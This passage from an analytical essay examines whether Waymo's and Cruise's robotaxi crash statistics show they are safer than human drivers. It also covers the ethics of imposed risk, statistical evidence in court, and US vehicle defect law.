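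Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that tests are independent. They find that if an assessor doesn't have enough confidence beforehand, even a good record eventually lowers the assessor's confidence that the system is reliable enough. Such an assessor should not start testing at all. In some scenarios, a clean record is less reassuring than one with a few failures. This is plausible if the tests may all have been alike, since a long clean run could then reflect one easy situation that the car met repeatedly.

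### What the crash records show

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% below the human benchmark.

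These percentages come from very different numbers of crashes. Working back from Waymo's rates, the 82% reduction is based on about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 that human drivers would have had. The 95% reduction is based on three serious crashes, compared with 58. That gap is too wide for chance to explain, even with so small a count. If the benchmark is right, the Poisson bound for three events still implies a reduction of at least 87%.

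The benefit varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and in many of the front-to-rear crashes another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed Waymo's crash reports and found 24 crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo, 19 of them from behind. Understanding AI's later *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes and again found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them.

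The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, checked the comparison by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the crash reports that driverless-car operators had to file with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. During that period, companies had to report almost any contact, including bumps that a human driver would ignore. After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and similar cases, the researchers had 736 crashes. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, counting "maybe" as yes.

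Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, it was 81% lower.

Austin was the exception, with a rate 3% above the human one, but that figure came from only two crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is compatible with any true rate between about 0.4 and 13 per million miles, a range that includes the human rate of 3.48, so the result is no evidence either way. Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

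The study's figures for darkness also look worse for Waymo than they are. It found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. These are shares of crashes, not crash rates, and a robotaxi service may do more of its driving at night. Even if Waymo and human drivers did the same proportion of their driving in the dark, the figures would imply that Waymo had about half as many crashes per mile in the dark. Nobody has published the mileage needed to calculate the actual rates.

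### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless car in the federal reports through 2024. By the 3/n rule, driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash rules out only fatal crash rates above 6 per 100 million miles.

A fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that was in a fatal crash, whoever died and whoever was at fault, so the human rate used for comparison should count vehicles the same way. The national rate of 1.09 counts people killed. If two human drivers collide and one dies, that rate counts one death, but two vehicles were in a fatal crash. In the IIHS data, human drivers' vehicles were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash on average, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

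Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, explaining that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its serious-crash category includes deaths and contains three crashes, apparently one in Phoenix and two in the San Francisco area, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. There could be others, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and sets aside those whose reports it has not obtained. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a site for lawyers and researchers, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. The total in Waymo's data is therefore probably between one and three.

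| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Below the human rate of 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | No |
| 3 | 2.9 | No |

Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars may well be in fewer, but one crash more or less could change whether the data prove it. The human benchmark is also rough, since it leaves out Atlanta and doesn't match the mix of streets where the cars drive.

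A man died in Dallas in August 2026, after the June cutoff and outside the five areas. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. The Waymo may have been unable to prevent this. A count of fatal crashes would still include it, as the human figures include similar cases. With so few events, one such crash can move Waymo across the line.

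### The claim that Waymo is 5.5 times worse

In August 2026 a podcast on car safety claimed that Waymo is 5.5 times worse than a human driver. The episode's notes don't include the calculation, but they contain the phrase "comparable human-driven cars" and a link to IIHS's table of driver deaths by make and model. The podcast therefore probably compared deaths, and its benchmark was probably the driver death rate in similar recent cars.

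Arithmetic supports this reading. A fleet with 5.5 times the national death rate would have had about 16 deaths in 271 million miles, but Waymo's data contain only three crashes with a serious injury or a death. So the benchmark must have been much lower than the national rate. If each of the three crashes had killed one person, a ratio of 5.5 would imply a benchmark of 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a fifth of the national figure.

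A table of driver deaths could produce such a low rate, because it leaves out passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles. A Waymo without a driver can't have a driver death, so any deaths counted for Waymo must be of other people. If the podcast compared those with driver deaths alone, it counted more kinds of victim for Waymo than for human drivers. IIHS also states its driver death rates per registered vehicle per year. A robotaxi covers far more miles in a year than a private car, so comparing the rates without adjusting for mileage would make Waymo look several times worse than it is.

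The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of benchmark. For crashes in which an airbag inflates, Waymo reports 0.29 per million miles for its own vehicles and 1.61 for human drivers, a rate about 5.5 times as high.

A reasonable question behind the podcast's claim is whether Waymo should have to beat people in new, well-equipped cars instead of the average driver. For injuries, the choice of comparison has made little difference so far. Waymo cites an insurance study, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in the newest vehicles. For deaths, it is unclear whether the choice matters, because even a comparison with all drivers is inconclusive.

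### Choosing the comparison

The average human driver is an easy standard in one respect, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues think comparisons with how people actually drive and with how well they could drive are both legitimate, but answer different questions. A sober, attentive driver with half the average injury crash rate would still have almost three times Waymo's rate, and would need a rate more than 82% below average to do better than Waymo. It is hard to check whether careful drivers achieve this, because public records do not show how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

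The choice of roads can change the result more. Teoh and colleagues put injury crashes by human drivers in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported crashes, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes.

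Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be a 47% reduction instead of 90%. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that IIHS would have excluded, and its cars do drive in the dense districts. When IIHS applied its own definition to both sides, it found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Waymo has the lower rate in each comparison, but how much lower depends on choices about injuries and location that the headline figure doesn't show.

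Neither comparison can fully match the conditions in which Waymo and humans drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day. Its results also include almost no driving in snow, so they are weak evidence for a city with hard winters.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to include them. Without that correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and the 82% reduction to 74%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious crashes and airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars. The human rate also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that US traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100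 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that beat an old benchmark might not beat a newer one.

Waymo's cars often drive empty. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This helps explain the lower injury rate but not the similar reduction in airbag crashes, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Empty trips also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that enough extra driving could reduce or reverse the benefit. At the current injury rates, however, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced before the number of injuries rose.

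Much of the data comes from Waymo, which has to report its crashes to NHTSA but publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS had to rely on those mileage figures. Two of the IIHS authors have also co-written research guidelines with Waymo staff. An ordinary error in the mileage would not change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the 82% reduction would fall to 80%.

Missing crashes could matter more, particularly for deaths and serious injuries, where one or two would make a noticeable difference. Mandatory reporting doesn't rule out omissions. In 2024 Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, agreed to a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. The reporting rules also changed in June 2025, when a federal amendment took effect (Waymo 2025). According to Teoh and colleagues, it raised the damage threshold for minor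 crashes, so counts of minor crashes from before and after that date are not comparable. Crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag must still be reported, so the change should have little effect on Waymo's main results.

Waymo is also the only company that outsiders can assess in this way, because its competitors publish little or no mileage data. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for comparing safety claims. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The researchers read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, which took so long that their results, published in July 2026, cover only the period through 2024.

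### Old miles and new software

Every calculation so far assumes that one unchanging system drove all the miles, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software and hardware releases. The company pools them because smaller portions would contain too few crashes to analyse, and it notes that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. It compares this to studies that pool data on different manufacturers' automatic brakes to estimate the technology's overall effect.

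Pooling is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but less suitable for predicting what the next release will do. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only if all of it used the same version of the software. The school-bus fault illustrates why, since Waymo introduced it with its August 2025 release and no amount of earlier driving could have revealed it.

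Under the strict view, a company must start its count again with every update. Suppose its fleet drives 30 million miles on one version. If there are no serious crashes, the upper bound is 0.1 per million miles, about half the human rate of 0.21, so even a single version can produce useful evidence about serious injuries. If there are no fatal crashes, the bound is 10 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate, so the company could never show that its fleet has fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.

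Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough for the assessor who started with 90% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and the new version needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million.

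The last figure is odd, because the new version would need only 69 million miles if it had no history. This happens because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its goal, but claims only that the new one is probably no worse. The example suggests that old miles are of little use unless the company can also show, for instance by rerunning staged tests, that an update has not made the car more dangerous.

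*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for reusing some evidence after a software update, and others that tie each stage of a deployment to the confidence gained in the previous stage. In a staged deployment, a company would release new software to a few cars first, which limits the harm if the software is less safe than the company believed.

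### Claims by severity and road

The strength of Waymo's evidence depends on how serious the harm is and where the cars are driving.

| Harm | City streets in Waymo's five areas | Freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Strong evidence of fewer crashes than average drivers: about 183 against 1,024 | No published comparison |
| Serious injury or death | Strong evidence of fewer crashes: three against 58 | No published comparison |
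| Death alone | Inconclusive: at most three known crashes against about six | No published comparison |

The freeway column is empty because Waymo's human benchmarks cover only surface streets, and the company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The IIHS study also excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years. The 95% reduction therefore gives no direct evidence about the freeway driving that California restricted.

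Waymo's city results may not carry over to freeways. Its cars have their largest advantage over human drivers at intersections, which freeways lack, and freeway crashes happen at higher speeds. If human drivers had 0.1 serious crashes per million freeway miles (an invented figure), Waymo would need 30 million freeway miles without a serious crash, or about 47 million with one, to show that its cars do no worse. It can't collect those miles while its cars stay off freeways.

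## Whether a safer average answers the people harmed

Suppose a company's fleet has driven enough miles to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers would. That leaves the moral question of whether this result justifies the deaths the fleet does cause.

Positive risk balance is the standard that a system is acceptable if it causes less total harm than the human activity it replaces. The case for it starts from the idea that each death counts equally, whoever dies and whatever kills them. The people a safer fleet saves therefore matter as much as the people it kills, even though nobody will ever know who they are. An authority that keeps such a fleet off the road because of one terrible crash allows more deaths than it prevents.

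Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who sees an imperative to expand driverless cars quickly, much as doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. It also quotes a co-author of a book on driverless cars, who thinks investigators would have halted a drug trial that caused as many deaths. That comparison leaves out the control group. Patients die in many successful trials, so the test is whether more of them die with the drug than without it. But investigators also examine unexpected serious reactions one by one, even when the treated patients are doing better overall.

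### Koopman's school crossing

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, imagines that autonomous cars replace every human driver in the United States overnight. Road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 of the dead are children in marked school-zone crossings, each hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman stresses that he does not expect this to happen, but he uses the case to argue that safety requires more than positive risk balance.

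The example casts doubt on the premise that only the number of deaths matters, but it is consistent with counting each death equally. Counting years of life instead would still favor the fleet, even though a child loses more years than an adult does. If each child lost 70 years and each of today's victims lost 40, the fleet would reduce the loss from 1.6 million years to 700,000. Anyone who still objects to the fleet must care about something other than the total number of deaths or years lost.

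It is hard to tell what that is, because the victims are children, the danger falls on one small group, and the cars break the law. Another of Koopman's examples isolates the distribution of risk, since nobody runs a red light and the victims are of all ages. Affluent people ride in robotaxis that never kill a passenger, while pedestrians' risk of being run over triples. Drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so about 22,600 would die in this example, yet total road deaths would fall by more than 17,000. A pedestrian who can't afford the rides could still reasonably ask why they should face more danger so that other people can be safer.

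Besides making this moral claim, Koopman expects that a headline about robotaxis killing 10,000 schoolchildren would overshadow one about 30,000 lives saved, and he says it would do so "for good reason". The public's reaction wouldn't settle the moral claim, because people could protest mistakenly or fail to protest a real wrong.

In a separate essay, *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman mainly argues that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. He admits that this may sound unfair, that most drivers consider themselves above average, and that hindsight will distort their judgments. He also imagines deaths falling from 40,000 to 40, with the remaining 40 all horrific and of a kind no human driver would cause, and allows that so large a benefit might make those deaths acceptable. Companies have good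 reason to prepare for the reactions he predicts, but regulators should be more careful about acting on them, because public anger alone does not show that anyone has been wronged.

### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 came close to testing the prediction. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from two reports that Cruise, then owned by General Motors, commissioned from a law firm and an engineering consultancy. An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She was in the Cruise car's lane for 2.6 seconds. In that time the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived.

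Oncoming traffic then blocked her, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver later fled. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of the car. The Cruise car could have avoided her by braking at once, but it hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car moved again. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was supposed to pull over after a side impact. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because it detected that something was wrong with its motion. She survived with severe injuries. Remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car did not wait for their advice. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that requiring their confirmation before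 any movement would have prevented the dragging.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. According to the law firm's findings, which Cruise later published, staff played or tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a video that ended at the impact. The law firm did not find that staff had intended to mislead regulators in those meetings.

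Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge and would pay a $500,000 fine.

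California had acted within weeks. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), dated 24 October, gave two grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise had to stop commercial operations until it showed that it had corrected the deficiencies, so it bore the same burden of persuasion as Waymo did three years later. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing but let it go on testing with a safety driver.

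The month before the crash, Cruise estimated that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* shows that the company made this comparison after its first million driverless miles. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 0.2 serious crashes over the same distance, so Cruise's record proved almost nothing about severe injuries.

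Cruise's chief executive nevertheless justified keeping the fleet on the road by citing the overall record and calling the crash an "extremely rare event". Cruise did not finish estimating how rare such crashes were until 26 October. In a recall filing with NHTSA, it estimated that another collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. This fault alone would then cause serious crashes at a rate from about 5% to as much as half that of human drivers for all causes combined.

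A good safety record could have helped Cruise argue against a long suspension, but it could not excuse the car's driving on after the impact. According to the engineering report that Cruise commissioned, an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Nor could the record excuse Cruise's omissions when it reported the crash. Those omissions damaged the record itself, because officials depend on companies to report crashes, and a company that leaves out the worst part of one gives them reason to doubt its other figures.

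Koopman argues that Cruise's poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced it to shut down its service. The DMV's order does not settle this, because it relied on both. But its safety ground was based on one car's behaviour in one crash, from which the department inferred only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. That was enough evidence to meet a burden of production, and the order then required Cruise to show that its cars could respond safely.

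### Prospects beforehand and complaints afterwards

The woman in San Francisco could ask what a lower crash rate has to do with her. Philosophers who study imposed risk disagree. Many start from contractualism, a theory most closely associated with T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists do not let many people's small complaints add up to outweigh one person's large one, so they would save one person from death before sparing any number of people a headache.

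In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) applies the theory to risk by asking how an action changes each person's prospects beforehand, which philosophers call the ex ante view. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

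A doctor who had only one child to treat, and cared only about her, would choose the riskier vaccine. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) uses illustrative scores of 10 for full health, 8 for life with a paralysed leg and 0 for death. These give the riskier vaccine an expected value of 9.99 for the child, compared with 8 for the alternative. The same is true of every other child, so when some of them die, the doctor can tell each family that the choice was in their own child's interest.

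Ex post contractualists, who hold the rival view, judge a choice by the complaints of the people who end up harmed. A child will almost certainly die from the riskier vaccine, and that child's complaint is much stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so these contractualists choose the safer vaccine.

Frick's reasoning supports a robotaxi fleet that lowers everyone's risk, but not Koopman's school-crossing fleet. If, hypothetically, five million children used those crossings, each would face a one in 500 chance of death every year. Replacing human drivers would spare the average American a risk of only about one in 8,000. The children would therefore have the strongest individual complaint, which on Frick's view would decide whether the fleet was acceptable.

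The ex post view seems more sympathetic to victims, but here it may favor the fleet. People die whichever option the authority chooses, and one person's death gives as strong a complaint as another's. Scanlon allows numbers to break such ties. If the harm itself is all that counts, an ex post contractualist would therefore prefer 10,000 deaths to 40,000, even if all 10,000 were children. To reject the fleet, an ex post contractualist must appeal to something else, such as the cars' lawbreaking.

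Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. In his main example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with a minor but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. On Rüger's numbers, each then has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view requires you to let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change whether you must save her.

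The objection matters for cars because companies can choose how much to find out. A fleet may seem to lower everyone's risk only because nobody has checked who is in danger. Once the company studies its recordings, it may discover that the danger is concentrated on people who work behind cones or children who ride a school bus. Frick partly answers the objection with a variation on the vaccine example, in which a very expensive test could identify the children who will die. He allows the vaccine without the test because there are justifiable limits on what people must spend on such information. A company that already has the recordings and could search them cheaply doesn't have that excuse.

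A different weakness of the ex post view is that it can forbid too much. Falling aircraft debris will eventually injure somebody who never flies, and that injury is worse than anyone else's lost holiday, so the view could forbid air travel. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles that truly avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risks. Such principles would also forbid human driving.

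Compensation can make the ex post view less strict. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people face the same one-in-a-million risk without benefiting from flights. The airlines could pay $500,000 to anyone who is hit, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both options have the same expected value, so Endörfer argues that the ex ante view gives Jeb no ground to reject the 50 cents. He considers it callous to tell an injured man that he has already received his share. An ex post contractualist can allow the flights as long as Jeb receives enough money to make up for his injury.

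Jeb is in much the same position as a road worker who never rides in a robotaxi. Even if officials were right to permit the service, the company should fully compensate that worker for an injury. Money can't fully compensate someone who dies, so compensation cannot answer every complaint. Suikkanen proposes a middle position that counts both the harm people suffer and the risk they live with. This seems closer to how people judge road safety than counting only one, but someone must still decide how much weight to give each.

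### The Blue Bus

Courts face a related problem when they must decide what happened in a single case. In a standard example, a bus runs someone off a dark road, and the victim can't tell which company's bus it was. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road. That share is well above what the usual civil standard of proof requires, yet most lawyers think the victim should lose if it is the only evidence. The example resembles *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 case in which the main evidence against a bus company was that it held the only franchise for the route. The highest court of Massachusetts ruled that the evidence was not enough for a jury to find the company liable.

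Most courts would accept an eyewitness who identified a blue bus, even if such witnesses are right only 80% of the time. Philosophers have offered several explanations for why courts treat this testimony differently from a bus company's share of the traffic. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in the 1980s that evidence should have a suitable causal connection to the event. Seeing a blue bus causes a witness to report one, but the crash has no effect on the company's share of the traffic.

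David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher later emphasised that good evidence is sensitive to the truth. If a red bus had caused the crash, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses. They connected this to incentives, because if market share decided liability, Blue Bus would pay for a crash whether or not its driver had been careful that night.

Martin Smith focuses on what would need explaining if the evidence turned out to be misleading. If a witness wrongly reports a blue bus, there must be some reason, such as bad light or a lie. But when the only evidence is that one company owns four in five buses, nothing needs explaining if the bus turns out to be one of the other fifth.

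Courts accept some statistical evidence. They convict people on DNA matches, whose strength is a probability, and in 1980 California's highest court let a woman seek damages from drug manufacturers in proportion to their market shares because she could not identify the one whose product had harmed her. Some scholars think courts should decide against Blue Bus, because always following the 80% probability would produce the fewest wrong verdicts. But Blue Bus would then pay for every crash involving an unidentified bus, though it causes only four-fifths of them, and its competitors would pay for none.

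A company relies on the same kind of evidence if it defends one crash with its fleet statistic. A better average does not show that a car handled a particular crash with reasonable care. Cruise's 74% figure would have been the same whether its car had stayed still or dragged the woman down the street. Similarly, a surgeon with the lowest death rate in the country can still leave a clamp inside a patient, and the death rate would be no defence.

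The same limit applies to critics. If 80% of a fleet's collisions with pedestrians came from one software fault, that would not prove that the fault caused the next one. Neither side usually has to rely on such figures, because a driverless car records its sensor data and its actions. A court or regulator should be suspicious if the company offers an average instead of those records.

Fleet statistics are still good evidence for deciding whether to permit a service, because that decision concerns thousands of future trips and averages are the right way to predict their total harm. They become bare statistics only when someone uses them to establish what one car did on a given night.

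### A limit on added risk

Koopman proposes that an acceptable fleet should meet each of several minimum standards, so that a company can't make up for failing one by doing better on another. One standard is positive risk balance, and another, which he calls "lack of risk transfer", rules out any substantive increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users.

Each of these two standards covers cases that the other misses. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. There may be no particular fault to repair or group in danger, but the roads could become more dangerous overall. A requirement that overall safety improve would stop that fleet, but a limit on added risk to groups might not.

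The two standards conflict less often than the school-crossing example suggests. Because all the deaths happen in school zones, an authority could keep the cars out of those zones and permit them everywhere else. If 1% of driving took place there, and human drivers did it with their average death rate, about 400 people would die each year instead of 10,000. The restriction would protect the children and also reduce total deaths. A concentrated danger is often easier to remove than a diffuse one, so the right comparison is usually between the unrestricted fleet and the same fleet under a restriction, rather than no fleet at all.

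The conflict is real when an authority can't separate the danger from the benefit. It can't do so in Koopman's example of affluent passengers, because pedestrians are nearly everywhere. The table shows what is lost by enforcing the limit in that example and in a milder, invented one.

| Yearly deaths | Pedestrians | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 7,522 | 32,478 | 40,000 |
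| Fleet that triples pedestrian deaths | 22,566 | 0 | 22,566 |
| Fleet that adds 1,000 pedestrian deaths | 8,522 | 21,478 | 30,000 |

If an authority forbids the fleet that triples pedestrian deaths, it protects about 15,000 pedestrians a year, but about 32,500 other people die, a net loss of more than 17,000 lives. If it forbids the milder fleet, it protects 1,000 pedestrians, but 11,000 other people die, a net loss of 10,000. Koopman accepts that his approach may at first save "not-quite-as-many lives", but that phrase understates losses of this size.

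An absolute limit is very hard to defend in the milder case, and even Frick does not set one. In one of his examples, a mine's owners can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on reducing the risk to future workers. Frick would rescue the trapped miner if this meant about two more deaths among 100 future workers. But he accepts that at some number of expected deaths, perhaps about 20, the owners should let the trapped miner die.

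The limit works better as a presumption against any fleet that increases the danger to an identifiable group. The company could rebut it by showing that it can't remove the added risk with a repair or restriction, that the total benefit is much larger than the added risk, and that it will compensate the people it injures. Officials should also consider each person's total risk, since many pedestrians ride in cars too. Someone whose risk rises slightly on foot but falls a lot in a car may be better off overall, and has a weaker complaint than someone who only walks.

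Officials would have to name the groups in advance. If they checked 20 groups that were no worse off, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one that seemed to be in more danger. Pedestrians and cyclists are obvious choices. In the comparison behind Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, there were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. These figures imply about seven pedestrian crashes where human drivers would have had 94, so Waymo has not made its passengers safer by endangering people on foot.

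The published categories do not include road workers or children near school buses, the two groups that Waymo's known faults put at risk. These groups are so small that years could pass before a difference appeared in injury counts. Officials would instead need to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers make errors per road closure or stopped school bus they encounter. Cameras at roadworks and on buses could supply the figures for human drivers.

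## How US vehicle defect law shifts the burden

In the United States, a carmaker can sell a new model without federal approval, and the government has to prove its case before it can force a recall. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets NHTSA order a company to tell owners about a safety defect and, under amendments of 1974, to fix it for free. If the company refuses, the government must go to federal court, where the judge weighs the evidence without deferring to the agency.

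There the government must prove two things, each to the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. The vehicle must have a defect, which the Act defines circularly as "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". The defect must also create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury when accidents happen. Much of the present meaning of these phrases comes from four lawsuits against General Motors (GM), which lawyers call Wheels, Pitman Arms, Carburetors and X-Cars. All four reached the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

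### Broken wheels on overloaded trucks

For the 1960 to 1965 model years, GM fitted a three-piece wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks. Some of the wheels broke, and GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with camper bodies. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 broken wheels. A statistician estimated that the number would have reached 1,503 if officials had contacted every owner who had reported a failure. GM had installed 810,000 of these wheels, so even the higher figure is about one failure for every 540 wheels.

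In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Leventhal (1975) held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, which includes any abuse the maker could reasonably foresee. He excluded ordinary ageing, since otherwise every worn tire would be a defect. He rejected both the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures is a defect whatever causes them and GM's argument that a failure should count only if the owner had kept to the specified load.

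A number of failures is significant if it is more than trivial, even if it is a small share of the parts sold. What counts as significant depends partly on how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to the vehicle's safety.

If the government shows a significant number of failures in a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, the court presumes that the failures happened in normal operation. The government does not have to explain why the parts broke. In federal civil cases, a presumption usually does not shift the burden of persuasion, but Leventhal placed that burden on the maker too, so GM had to prove that gross, unforeseeable abuse had broken the wheels. He reasoned that the government would otherwise have to prove, for each truck, that the owner had never grossly overloaded it.

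GM still got a chance to go to trial on that question, because some of the government's own witnesses described very heavy loads. One loaded truck had weighed 9,700 pounds, though the correct limit for trucks with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds. But a plate on every truck gave the maximum as 7,500 pounds, and GM's 1965 brochure showed a truck carrying a camper and towing a motorboat, so GM would have had trouble persuading a court that it could not foresee such use.

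### Lost steering and engine fires

GM admitted that the pitman arms in its 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs were defective. A pitman arm passes the driver's steering to the front wheels, and if it breaks, the driver can't steer. GM had sold 26,424 replacements, about six times as many as it sold for the models of adjacent years. GM argued that the risk was still reasonable because the arms broke only in parking and other slow, tight turns. The cars had covered about 24 billion miles without a documented injury or death from the fault. For the cars still in use, GM's expert predicted about two injuries and a less than 1% chance of a death.

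The trial judge accepted this. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) reversed the judgment in a few sentences. The pitman arms had failed while people were driving, and a driver loses control of the car when one fails. The majority held that these undisputed facts established an unreasonable risk despite an excellent record over 24 billion miles, and that the government should have won without a trial.

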